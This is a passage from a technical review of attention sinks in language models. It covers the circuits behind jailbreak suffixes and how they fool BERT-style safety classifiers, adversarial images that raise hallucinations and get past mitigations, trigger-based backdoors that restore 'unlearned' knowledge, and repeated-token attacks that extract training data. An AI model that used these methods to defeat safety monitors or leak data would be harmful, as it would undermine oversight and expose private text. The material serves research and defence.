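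The paper also based a defence on the circuit. A copy of the model without the circuit generated the first token of the answer, and the original model continued from there. The copy avoided opening with "Sure", and the answers tended to become refusals. A random first token worked less well, so the benefit did not come only from disturbing the start of the answer. This fits the knockout result, because the suffix dominates the template tokens, and the model predicts the start of its answer at those tokens.

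Other studies disagree about how much of a model's information about harmfulness survives an attack. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the internal features that represent a prompt as harmful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin et al., 2026) found that attacks suppress some early attention heads, but that safety signals in the middle layers persist.

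For suffixes, where the signals are measured could explain part of the difference. A suffix can't change the hidden states of the request before it, so the signals should be intact there, but they could be much weaker at the template tokens. Other kinds of jailbreak rewrite the whole prompt and can change the signals everywhere, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. It still suggests that a monitor should examine the request's own tokens as well as the last token of the prompt.

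Models without a causal mask lack that protection. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* studied GCG attacks on four safety classifiers from the BERT family, in which every token can attend to every other. The attack signal first formed in early feed-forward neurons at the suffix's positions, then spread to the other tokens through the suffix's keys. Separate searches produced different strings that relied on the same small set of neurons.

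This sequence only broadly resembles the later steps of the sink circuit in LLaMA-2, because the neurons in the classifiers carry a signal that changes the verdict. It suggests that attention may be the second step of a suffix attack, in which case a defence aimed only at attention would not affect the first.

### Images that turn the model's own words into sinks

An image can also lead a model to create sinks in its answer. A multimodal language model converts an image into vectors that it processes alongside the text. It hallucinates when it describes objects or details that the image doesn't show. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced some hallucinations to sinks in the model's answer, then built images that cause more of these sinks to form.

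They began with the data used to train such models to follow instructions. For one large dataset, GPT-4 wrote the answers using captions and the locations of objects in the pictures. The answers usually start with what the picture shows and then add a general summary, trivial details or associations that nobody asked for. For example, a description of children using laptops is followed by a comment on the modern learning environment.

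Wang and colleagues measured this drift with CLIPScore, which converts a picture and a sentence into vectors and takes their cosine similarity. A sentence closely related to the picture gets a high score. The scores in the training answers fell after the first few sentences. Models trained on this data, such as InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, showed the same decline when they described new pictures, whichever of three decoding methods they used.

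Sink tokens tended to appear where the decline began. In one example, a model correctly described two men competing for a frisbee in a park. After a sink token, it added several balls and a parked car that were not in the picture. The pattern also appeared in MiniGPT-4, which was trained on different data. Up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's answers were tokens with little meaning, such as articles and punctuation.

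These sinks also seem to carry information. In the middle layers, their hidden states were more similar to the input as a whole than those of other generated tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the sinks gather a summary of the picture and the conversation, and that the model relies too heavily on this summary when it generates the following words. A summary is enough to continue a plausible description of a park, but it may not record whether the park has a car in it.

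The timing alone is weak evidence for this. Scores fall over the course of an answer, so the text after almost any token in the middle will tend to score lower than the text before it. A fairer comparison would use ordinary full stops at similar points. CLIPScore also measures relevance rather than truth, so a remark about a lively atmosphere may score poorly without being false.

The attack is a stronger test because it changes the sinks deliberately. Wang and colleagues altered images so that sink tokens would form in the answer, and counted the hallucinations with help from GPT-4. Across six multimodal models, the altered images increased hallucinated sentences by up to 10.90% and hallucinated words by up to 12.74%. However, the altered images also acted on the models' hidden states, which could cause mistakes even without a sink, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks.

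The increases are modest, and these figures are the maximums. They could still matter because the answers kept their general quality, which makes a false detail hard to notice, especially for someone who relies on the model because they can't see or interpret the image. Repeated-token divergence is easier to notice because it produces text that is plainly off the subject. Wang and colleagues mention medicine and autonomous driving among the fields at risk, but their experiments concerned general image descriptions.

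The altered images also affected models whose internals the attackers could not see, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both since replaced by newer models. The cluster attack differs in this respect, since its token groups are known only in LLaMA-2. The image attack might transfer because many models already tend to add loosely related material after the main description, so it would only need to encourage that tendency.

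Wang and colleagues report that the attack overcame three kinds of mitigation. The first changes how the model selects each word. OPERA, for example, penalises the column-shaped patterns that sinks leave in attention maps, and VCD compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy. The second kind retrains the model, for example on corrected data or to stop before its answers become too long. The third checks the finished answer by having a separate model revise it or several models debate its accuracy.

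OPERA is the most relevant to the mechanism because it acts directly on the sinks. Hallucinations that remain under OPERA's penalty could come from sinks that it fails to suppress, or from changes in the hidden states that don't depend on sinks. Comparing the number of sinks with and without the penalty would help distinguish these two causes.

Removing every sink could also do harm. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews later work on multimodal models, including a study by Choi and colleagues that distinguishes sinks passed on by the image encoder from those that form inside the language model. They found that sinks help to represent the scene as a whole but make local details less precise. A model without them might invent fewer objects but describe the general scene less well. Vision researchers have also tried storing this global information in dedicated extra tokens called registers.

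### Backdoors at sink positions

Suffixes and altered images work on models whose training was not tampered with. A backdoor, by contrast, requires the attacker to interfere with training so that the model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) studies backdoors in unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The backdoored model appears to have forgotten the knowledge but recovers it when the trigger is present. The backdoor persisted better when the trigger was near the start of the input, where sinks normally form. Such an attack uses the natural sink without creating another, so a defence that looks for extra sinks would probably miss it.

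## 2025 and 2026: Later tests of the explanation

Yona and colleagues found the heads that mark the first token only in LLaMA-2, so it remained unclear how other models recognise it. In 2026, Kiya and colleagues varied, one at a time, three things that set the first position apart: it usually holds the BoS token, it has the first index in the position encoding, and the causal mask forces it to attend only to itself. They tested LLaMA-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are values of their sink metric at the usual threshold of 0.3, for 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens.

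### Moving the BoS token

They first swapped the BoS token with the token at position 16. They could do this in only three of the models, because Qwen2 and Pythia do not start their input with a BoS token by default.

| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 1, after the swap | Position 16, normal | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
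| Mistral-7B | 98.3% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 63.8% |

The BoS token became a sink at position 16 in all three models. In the two Llama models, the ordinary token that replaced it at the front was also a sink, so a token can become a sink in these models either by being BoS or by coming first. If an application let users enter the BoS token, they could therefore induce a sink with a very simple input.

Mistral depends far more on the BoS token than the other four models do. Without it, only 3.4% of Mistral's heads had a sink on the first token, compared with 73% to 93% in the others. The choice of threshold exaggerates the gap somewhat, since Mistral's figure is 22.6% at a threshold of 0.2.

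This is hard to reconcile with the repetition results. The convergence theorem implies that a long run of copies approaches the state of a lone token, so if a lone token is barely a sink in Mistral, its copies should not be sinks either. Yet Yona and colleagues reported that about 1,200 repeats were enough to produce sinks in Mistral. They used an earlier, instruction-tuned version of the model and relied on hidden-state norms, which might be large even on a token that attracts only moderate attention.

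The order of events also differs in Mistral. In LLaMA-2, the relocated BoS token developed massive activations in the second layer and attracted attention starting in the third, as expected from the original circuit. In Mistral, it attracted attention before its massive activations appeared. Something other than a very large hidden state must have drawn the attention at first, perhaps the BoS token's own embedding.

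### Changing the position index

To test the role of position encoding, Kiya and colleagues removed BoS and rotated the first token's key as if it were at a random later position. If attention to the first token depended on its RoPE index, this should have weakened the sink. The sink metric fell most in Qwen2, from 81.7% to 79.3%. It rose slightly in Pythia and from 3.4% to 15.3% in Mistral.

The first token gives itself 100% of its attention whatever its key, so this change cannot alter its hidden state in any layer, only how strongly later tokens attend to it. The sink persisted even though RoPE encodes relative position, which made the key appear to some of those tokens to come from a position after their own. That never happens in training.

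By the same reasoning, RoPE can't mark the first token, because a token that attends only to itself ends up in the same state however RoPE rotates its key and query. RoPE could still help stop other tokens from becoming sinks. The experiment does not rule this out, because it left the queries and all the other keys unchanged.

### Forcing a token to attend to itself

That leaves self-concentration, in which a token gives all its attention to itself. Kiya and colleagues imposed it on the token at position 16, again without BoS, first in all layers, then in the first three, and then in layer 1 alone.

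| Model | Normal | All layers | Layers 1–3 | Layer 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 77.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 13.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 47.4% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 44.4% |

The intervention directly adds only about 0.02 to these figures. It sets a token's attention to itself to 1, and that is one of the 49 weights the metric averages. The rest must come from later tokens, which could have attended elsewhere. Positions 15 and 17 did not become sinks. The metric also rose at positions 8 and 32, and the effect at position 16 appeared in mathematics problems and general web text too. Massive activations accompanied the new sinks.

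The new sink takes attention from the natural one. At a stricter threshold of 0.5, the share of LLaMA-2's heads with a sink on the first token fell from 88.2% to 53.6%, while only 1% had the new sink, at position 16. Most heads evidently divided their attention between the two.

Self-concentration in the middle or late layers had practically no effect, so the token is marked early, which agrees with the original circuit. The last column fits that circuit less well. If Kiya and colleagues count layers from one, as their formulas do, then LLaMA-2 is supposed to mark its first token in layer 1. Self-concentration there should have been enough, but it raised the metric only from 0.7% to 2.4%.

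The two findings are compatible if the mark is fragile. LLaMA-2's sink neurons are in the feed-forward part of the second layer, so a token passes through that layer's attention before reaching them. A real first token attends only to itself there too. The token at position 16 mixed with its neighbours again, which may have erased the mark. A long run of copies avoids this because each copy mostly attends to near-identical tokens in both layers. For a cluster attack to work, its different tokens would have to stay similar enough through the second layer too. The large norms that Yona and colleagues measured after that layer suggest that their pairs did stay similar enough.

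### Value-non-mixing

Self-concentration brings a token's attention output closer to its own value vector. Kiya and colleagues propose that a token becomes a sink when the two are equal, with no different value averaged in, a state they call value-non-mixing. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so in ordinary text only the first token, which can attend only to itself, meets this condition exactly. Copies of a single token also meet it because their values are identical.

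Researchers can therefore use repetition to test value-non-mixing without forcing any token to attend to itself. Kiya and colleagues built inputs by repeating a randomly chosen token many times without BoS, and in some of them placed one different token first, second or third. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position of a uniform input had massive activations. When the input contained a different token, massive activations occurred only at the copies before it, or at the different token itself if it came first. They subsided at later positions, whose outputs mixed two values. LLaMA-2 and Qwen2 behaved the same way.

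On uniform inputs, the sink metric for the first position was zero in all five models, as Gu and colleagues had found with LLaMA and Mistral. Including a single different token restored the sink at the first position. When that token was in second place, 65% of LLaMA-2's heads gave the first position more than half their attention, compared with only 8% when it was in third place. This is probably because two unmixed copies of the repeated token then came before the different one and divided the attention between them.

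Mistral and Pythia gave much weaker results on 64-token inputs, but input length makes a large difference. The table shows the metric for the first position when the different token came second.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 90.0% | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3% | 80.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 78.8% | 54.0% | 37.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2% | 15.7% | 3.0% |
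| Pythia-1B | 60.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five models followed the pattern at 16 tokens, since the metric for uniform inputs of that length stayed below 1%. Short inputs inflate the metric because perfectly even attention gives the first of 16 tokens an average of 0.21. This explains why most heads passed a threshold of 0.2 even on uniform inputs. A threshold of 0.3 avoids this problem.

The decline with length could come from the dilution described by the convergence theorem. As the run grows, the different token loses influence, and later copies become nearly unmixed again and take attention from the first position. The metric also falls with length in ordinary text, but less steeply. When Kiya and colleagues forced self-concentration at position 16, lengthening the passages from 32 to 256 tokens lowered Mistral's metric from 17.7% to 13.8%, while the repeated-token metric fell from 30.0%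 to 3.0% over the same range. Pythia's attention maps also fit this explanation, because the different token and the token right after it received less attention than the other copies. Counting the massive activations after the different token as the run grows would be a more direct test.

### Heads that look for other tokens

Value-non-mixing and the earlier account of "other token detectors" both start from the fact that the causal mask lets the first token receive only its own value. They differ on what distinguishes later tokens from the first. According to Yona and colleagues, certain first-layer heads in LLaMA-2 direct a token's attention away from itself. Value-non-mixing doesn't require such heads, because almost any attention pattern mixes different values in ordinary text, and this helps it fit more models.

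Accounting for LLaMA-2's behaviour may require both explanations. One different token at the start of a 64-token input kept the later copies from developing massive activations. If all attention scores were equal, the last copy would give that token less than 2% of its attention, which seems too little to have that effect. If the different token scored 3 higher than each copy, as in the earlier example for these heads, it would receive about 24%.

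Value-non-mixing is also a less complete explanation. The next part of the network receives only a vector, with no record of how many values went into it, so some property of the vector must distinguish it from a mixed one. In LLaMA-2, that property could be the direction that separates first tokens from later ones. Kiya and colleagues do not identify the property in other models.

The accounts also give different predictions for inputs without repetition. The strict version of value-non-mixing rules out the cluster attack, because different tokens normally have different values and the second token always receives a mixture. The large norms on the second words of the published pairs are evidence against this version. A version that allows degrees of mixing could explain them if the words' values were similar enough, and Kiya and colleagues suggest developing a continuous "Value Mixing Index"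 for this purpose. Alternatively, a shared head may matter more than similar values.

Forcing self-concentration in one head at a time could help show whether a single head marks the token or the overall degree of mixing matters. Suppose the token at position 16 belongs to a group that one first-layer head handles. If that head marks the token, forcing it alone should produce most of the effect, and forcing all the others should produce little. If the overall degree of mixing matters, the effect should depend on how much the heads together contribute to the token's state. In LLaMA-2, both tests would also have to keep the token unmixed in the second layer, because the result for layer 1 alone was weak.

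### GPT-2 finds its first token by another route

GPT-2 identifies its first token by a learned position vector, as Gu and colleagues had shown in GPT2-XL. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the mechanism in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters.

GPT-2 adds a constant vector b, called the query bias, to every query in a head. If W_q and W_k are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and one leaves out a similar bias in the keys, the score between tokens i and j splits into two parts:

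(x(i)W_q) · (x(j)W_k) + b · (x(j)W_k)

The second part doesn't depend on i. If it is large for some token j, every later token tends to attend to j, whatever that later token contains. In most of GPT-2's deeper layers, this part is much larger for the first position than for any other. The first feed-forward block gives the first position's vector three very large entries out of 768, and the query biases are tuned to respond to those entries.

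Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one component of the model at a time and running it on 300 excerpts of prose, mathematics and computer code. They measured the share of attention that tokens in the second half of each 40-token excerpt gave to the first position. The average was 56.3% in the unmodified model. The table shows how much of this attention remained after each change.

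| Change | Attention remaining |
|---|---|
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 6.2% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large entries | 65.2% |
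| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 100.0% |

The second row shows that an unmixed output is not enough to create a sink in GPT-2, which limits how far value-non-mixing can generalise. When the first token is given the second position's vector, it still attends only to itself, so its attention output is still unmixed, but it loses 97% of the attention it normally attracts.

Ran-Milo and colleagues call every component of the circuit necessary, which is too strong a claim for some of them. Almost half the attention remained without any query biases, and they acknowledge that other components must contribute. Skipping every feed-forward block also damages the model in many ways, so that result is weak evidence about the sink.

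They point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without feed-forward blocks and without position encodings. So no part of GPT-2's circuit can be essential to sinks in general, and a patch for one model's circuit may not work in another. The same should be true of attacks, because repeating a token, for example, doesn't change the position vectors that GPT-2's circuit uses.

### Amplification in later layers

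The second stage of the original circuit, in which a feed-forward block enlarges the marked token, has held up better. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found across several model families that massive activations arise in a single layer and then persist, and that attention sinks begin in the next layer. In Qwen3-4B, which has no BoS token, the massive activations arise in layer 7. The normalisation step before the feed-forward block makes the first token stand out, and the block then enlarges it by a factor of several hundred.

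A defence that monitors the second layer, where LLaMA-2's sinks form, would be too early to detect the sinks in Qwen3-4B, which form in layer 7. The explanation also does not account for how the first token in Qwen3-4B stays distinguishable until that layer.

Secondary sinks form later still, at layer 22 in DeepSeek-14B, according to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*. The researchers found them in long solutions to competition mathematics problems, at positions such as 1,120 and 9,530. The tokens usually carried little meaning, but by layer 19, before becoming sinks, they already formed a group separate from other uninformative tokens.

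Value-non-mixing is unlikely to explain these sinks. A token at position 1,120 has more than a thousand others before it, so its attention output will normally mix their values with its own unless it attends almost entirely to itself. Kiya and colleagues had limited their claim to the first position and left naturally occurring sinks elsewhere as an open question.

Among 11 model families, the study found secondary sinks mainly in the Qwen line. In some small models, they became prominent only after further training on mathematics. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat also had a sink after the first token, but it formed at the same layer as the first token's sink and lasted as long. The study used normal reasoning text, so it does not show whether an attacker could trigger secondary sinks deliberately. If an attacker could, a monitor in the early layers would miss them.

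### High entropy as a cause of leakage

None of these experiments explains why a model that has lost its task should recite its training data. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, propose an explanation that does not refer to sinks. They link leakage to uncertainty about the next token, which they measure by the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −[p(1) log₂ p(1) + p(2) log₂ p(2) + …]

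Here p(1), p(2) and so on are the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero if the model is certain. An even choice among 16 tokens gives 4 bits, and an even choice among 100 gives about 6.6.

Ko and colleagues gave 500 prompts to Llama 2 70B, each asking it to repeat a token. The model diverged in 78% of cases, but usually into meaningless text. In their printed example of real leakage, entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the model recited a psalm. They conclude that sustained high entropy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leakage.

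There is very little evidence for this conclusion in the case of repetition. Their results table shows that repetition caused verbatim leakage from this model at a rate of 0.2%, or one output in 500. Their entropy averages come from two other attacks. When they prompted a model with random tokens, mean entropy was 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage, compared with 6.10 bits in outputs without one. When they first fine-tuned a model and then gave it snippets from Wikipedia, mean entropy was 7.21 bits before a memorised passage and 3.81 bits in outputs without one.

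The comparison also uses tokens from different positions. Ko and colleagues measured entropy over the five tokens just before the memorised passage in outputs with leakage, but over the first five tokens in the others. Entropy may vary over the course of an answer for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so a fairer control would use tokens at matching positions.

Stronger evidence comes from a search for inputs that kept the model's predictions uncertain. The table shows how often each kind of input led the model to copy at least 50 consecutive tokens from known training text.

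| Input | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a token | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Snippet from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Input chosen for high entropy | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

In every model, inputs chosen for high entropy produced at least twice as much leakage as random tokens, which is hard to explain if entropy is irrelevant. But the search for these inputs could also have changed other things. It produces strings of unrelated tokens, and Ko and colleagues do not report measuring attention sinks in them.

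The effect was also much weaker in a chat model. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, inputs chosen for high entropy leaked training text in 1.2% of cases, the same rate as random tokens. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions paired with the wrong answers, the rates rose to 3.0% for high-entropy inputs (15 of 500 prompts) and 2.4% for random tokens (12 of 500). Most of the increase therefore came from the fine-tuning, which weakens the chat training.

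High entropy can't be necessary for every kind of leakage, because a model given the first lines of a famous poem may recite the rest with great confidence. Ko and colleagues limit their claim to attacks in which the attacker doesn't know in advance which text will come out. In such attacks, the spike in entropy may only mark where one text ends and another begins. Many different documents could follow there, so uncertainty would be high whether or not the next one was memorised.

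Both accounts could also be partly right, with sinks and entropy as steps in the same process. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition makes the model behave as if a new document had begun. A model's predictions are highly uncertain at the start of a document, so sinks that imitate a first token might raise entropy, and the model might then produce the opening of a memorised text by chance.

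### An experiment to separate the two

Telling these possibilities apart would require changing sinks and entropy independently. OLMo 7B would be a suitable model because its training data are public, so leaks can be verified. Repetition would be a poor starting point because, even at Llama 2 70B's rate of 0.2%, 10,000 prompts would yield only about 20 leaks. The same number of inputs chosen for high entropy would yield about 600 in OLMo at the rate Ko and colleagues measured.

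The experimenter would first need to check whether these inputs create additional sinks in OLMo, and which neurons enlarge them. A patch like the one Yona and colleagues designed could then suppress the sinks without changing the inputs. For the reverse condition, self-concentration could create sinks in ordinary passages where the model's predictions were confident.

| Condition | If sinks cause leakage directly | If high entropy causes it |
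|---|---|---|
| Sinks suppressed, entropy still high | Leakage falls | Leakage stays about the same |
| Sinks added, entropy still low | Leakage rises | Leakage stays about the same |

Both rows require measuring entropy after the intervention. If suppressing the sinks also lowered entropy and leakage, that would support the combined account. To check this account, the experimenter could raise entropy again without restoring the sinks, for example by choosing new inputs for the patched model. If leakage returned, sinks would matter only because they make the model uncertain.

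## 2023 to 2026: Architectures and training methods that avoid sinks

The sink-neuron patch prevents additional sinks but keeps the natural one, because a trained model depends on it. Since 2023, researchers have also built models that don't depend on a sink, usually by giving each head another way to do nothing. Most of these researchers wanted models that were easier to compress, trained more stably or handled longer texts. A model without sinks could still be vulnerable to repeated tokens, because in LLaMA-2 that vulnerability begins in the first layer, which can't distinguish a single token from a long run of copies.

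### An extra term in the softmax denominator

The smallest change is the one Miller proposed in 2023, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / [1 + exp(s(i,1)) + … + exp(s(i,i))]

In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of −5 and values of 0, 6 and 3, the extra 1 cuts each token's weight from a third to 0.0066 and the head's output from 3 to 0.06. The ratio between any two weights stays the same.

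Miller wanted to make models easier to quantise, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. A few very large activations make this difficult because the number format has to cover their whole range. He blamed them on attention heads that have nothing useful to add but can't give every token a weight near zero. He wrote that he was 99.44% sure that adding 1 to the softmax denominator would solve the problem, though he had run no experiments. He also noted that putting a vector of zeros at the start of every input would have the same effect, provided the network added no biases to it. This vector would act as a sink token with no content, because its key would score 0 with every query, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and its value would add nothing to the output.

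OpenAI adopted a learned version in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in its softmax denominator, which lets it pay no attention to any token. If b is this bias, the formula given in *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) amounts to replacing Miller's 1 with exp(b):

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / [exp(b) + exp(s(i,1)) + … + exp(s(i,i))]

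*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model treats b as the score of one more token, then discards the weight this token receives without scaling up the other weights. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the biases add only 2,304 numbers to its 116.8 billion parameters.

The extra learned term is particularly useful in gpt-oss because alternate attention layers can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. In a longer text, these layers can't use the first token as a sink, but the learned term is always available. The streaming experiment showed how badly an ordinary model can fail when it can no longer attend to its first tokens.

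The term has a fixed size, but the sum it is added to grows with the length of the text. If b is 0 and every token scores −5, the tokens together receive 2% of the weight in a text of three tokens but 87% in a text of 1,000. A head that does nothing in a short prompt could therefore become active in a long one, unless training has given it a larger b or much lower scores. A 128-token window limits the effect, capping the tokens' total weight at 46% in this example. *Affine-Scaled Attention* makes a related criticism, that the term gives a model only limited control over its attention weights.

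### Gates on a head's output

Instead of changing softmax, a model can scale down what a head produces. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 30 variants, most of them in a model with 15 billion parameters. If o(i) is a head's output for token i and h(i) is that token's normalised hidden state, the gated output is

o′(i) = o(i) ⊙ σ(h(i)W)

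Here W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The attention weights still sum to one, but when the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output, whichever tokens it attends to.

The table shows the main variants after training on 400 billion tokens. Each activation figure is the average, over all layers, of the largest activation in each layer.

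| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One for each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
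| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row supports the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and with this gate the sink stayed almost as strong as without one. Perplexity still improved, so part of the gain in quality is unrelated to sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to the gate's position between two matrices that process the values one after the other. With nothing between them, the two matrices are equivalent to a single, restricted matrix, and the gate lets the head compute more complicated functions.

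Gating the values reduced the largest activations by 88% but left the first token with 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token, although their figures show a fall of more than a third. They also conclude that a sink can form without massive activations. A defender who monitors hidden-state norms could therefore miss the sinks in such a model.

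Researchers at Qualcomm had already proposed gates for older kinds of transformer, and Miller had objected that these gates introduced millions of new parameters. Qiu and colleagues' version with one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters to a model of 15 billion. Their version with a gate for each entry adds 201 million, but using the same number for extra heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Gating increased running time by less than 2%.

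The gate also made training more stable. In one setting with a high learning rate, training succeeded only with a gate. On RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, 79.77 and 79.50. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the position encoding, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. The researchers suggest that the ungated model's sinks couldn't adapt to the changed encoding without further training, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

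Most of the authors belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next as a recent model that uses the design.

### Rectified softmax

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero:

A(i,j) = max(exp(s(i,j)) − 1, 0) / [|exp(s(i,1)) − 1| + … + |exp(s(i,i)) − 1|]

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still enlarges the denominator. If three tokens have scores of 1, −1 and −1, the first gets a weight of 0.58 and the others get none. If every score is negative, the head outputs zero.

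Zuhri and colleagues first tried leaving negative scores out of the denominator as well as the numerator. The weights then summed to one whenever any score was positive, and sinks still formed. The model also trained less well than one with ordinary softmax, which they attribute to heads that produced only zeros and received no training signal that would let them recover. Keeping the negative scores in the denominator solved both problems.

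They trained models of 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters with both softmax and Softpick. No head in either Softpick model had a sink on the first token, compared with 63.41% of heads in the smaller softmax model and 14.96% in the larger. The drop between the two softmax models doesn't fit Barbero and colleagues' prediction that larger models form more sinks, but two models of one design are weak evidence against it.

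The small Softpick model performed about as well as its softmax counterpart, but the large one was clearly worse. Its perplexity per word on Wikipedia text was 17.87, compared with 15.10 for the large softmax model. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 43.51%, compared with 49.43%. Both large models used the same training settings, so tuning the settings for Softpick might narrow the gap.

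The formula itself may also cause problems in long texts. If one relevant token scores 5 and 10,000 others score −1, the relevant token gets only 2.3% of the weight. The rest goes to no token, so the head's output is small even though it attends to the right token.

Zuhri and colleagues also compared several designs in short training runs of 340-million-parameter models. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate the hidden states, and it is 3 for a normal distribution.

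| Design | Heads with a sink on the first token | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 6,453 | 271 |
| Softmax with 1 added | 16.36% | 574 | 84 |
| Softmax with a learned term, as in gpt-oss | 8.78% | 1,800 | 107 |
| Gated attention | 2.00% | 136 | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 282 | 59 |

Miller was partly right, since adding 1 to the softmax denominator cut the largest activation by more than two thirds and halved the number of heads with a sink. The length problem may explain the remaining sinks. To output almost nothing in a long text, a head must either push every score far down or raise a single one, and raising one creates a sink. The learned term left fewer sinks than adding 1 did, but kurtosis was higher.

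These were single runs of 10,000 training steps, a tenth of the full length, with no measurement of quality. The softmax figure rose from 34.89% to 63.41% with full training, so the other figures could change too. The third row describes a small model with the same kind of term as gpt-oss, so it is weak evidence of how many sinks remain in gpt-oss itself.

### Sink tokens, BoS and document packing

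Developers can also accept that a sink will form and choose its position. To do this, they place a dedicated sink token, which is a learned vector, before every input during training. Registers do a similar job in image models. The survey by Su and colleagues lists such learned tokens under ways of using sinks, separately from methods for removing them.

A BoS token that always comes first has the same effect, and how much a model relies on it depends on how developers arrange the training data. Training examples have a fixed length, so developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces. With an ordinary causal mask, a token can attend to unrelated documents earlier in the same piece, which intra-document masking prevents.

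Barbero and colleagues compared these choices in models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. The table shows their results with intra-document masking.

| BoS in training | BoS at inference | Sink metric | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Always in first place | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
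| Always in first place | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Without BoS, intra-document masking reduced the sink metric from about 65% with an ordinary causal mask to 28.23%, and the loss was also slightly lower. The metric covers only the first position, so sinks may have formed at other positions in some heads.

The models trained with BoS before each document performed almost as well when it was missing, probably because many of their training sequences began in the middle of a document and they learned to work without it. The models trained with BoS always in first position did not learn to work without it.

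These choices don't remove sinks, but they change how a model identifies them, which could affect its vulnerability to repeated tokens. By the convergence theorem, the state of a repeated word approaches that of the word alone as the run gets longer. If a model forms a sink only on BoS, a word alone isn't a sink, so a long run of copies shouldn't create any. This prediction may not hold, because repeated tokens in Mistral developed large norms even though the model depends heavily on BoS.

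### Whether a model needs its sink

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for effective long-context learning because they limit mixing between tokens. Ran-Milo's proof appears to support the stronger claim that some tasks are impossible without sinks. If so, a model designed to avoid sinks should perform worse on some tasks.

The proof concerns what softmax needs to produce a zero, so it doesn't apply to these designs, which can produce one in other ways. Ran-Milo notes that it also extends to any attention function that meets two conditions: the weights always sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never increases the weight of another. The extra denominator term and Softpick both violate the first condition, since their total weight can fall to zero or arbitrarily close to it. A gate acts after the weights have been applied, and Ran-Milo names gated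 attention as an architecture without sinks.

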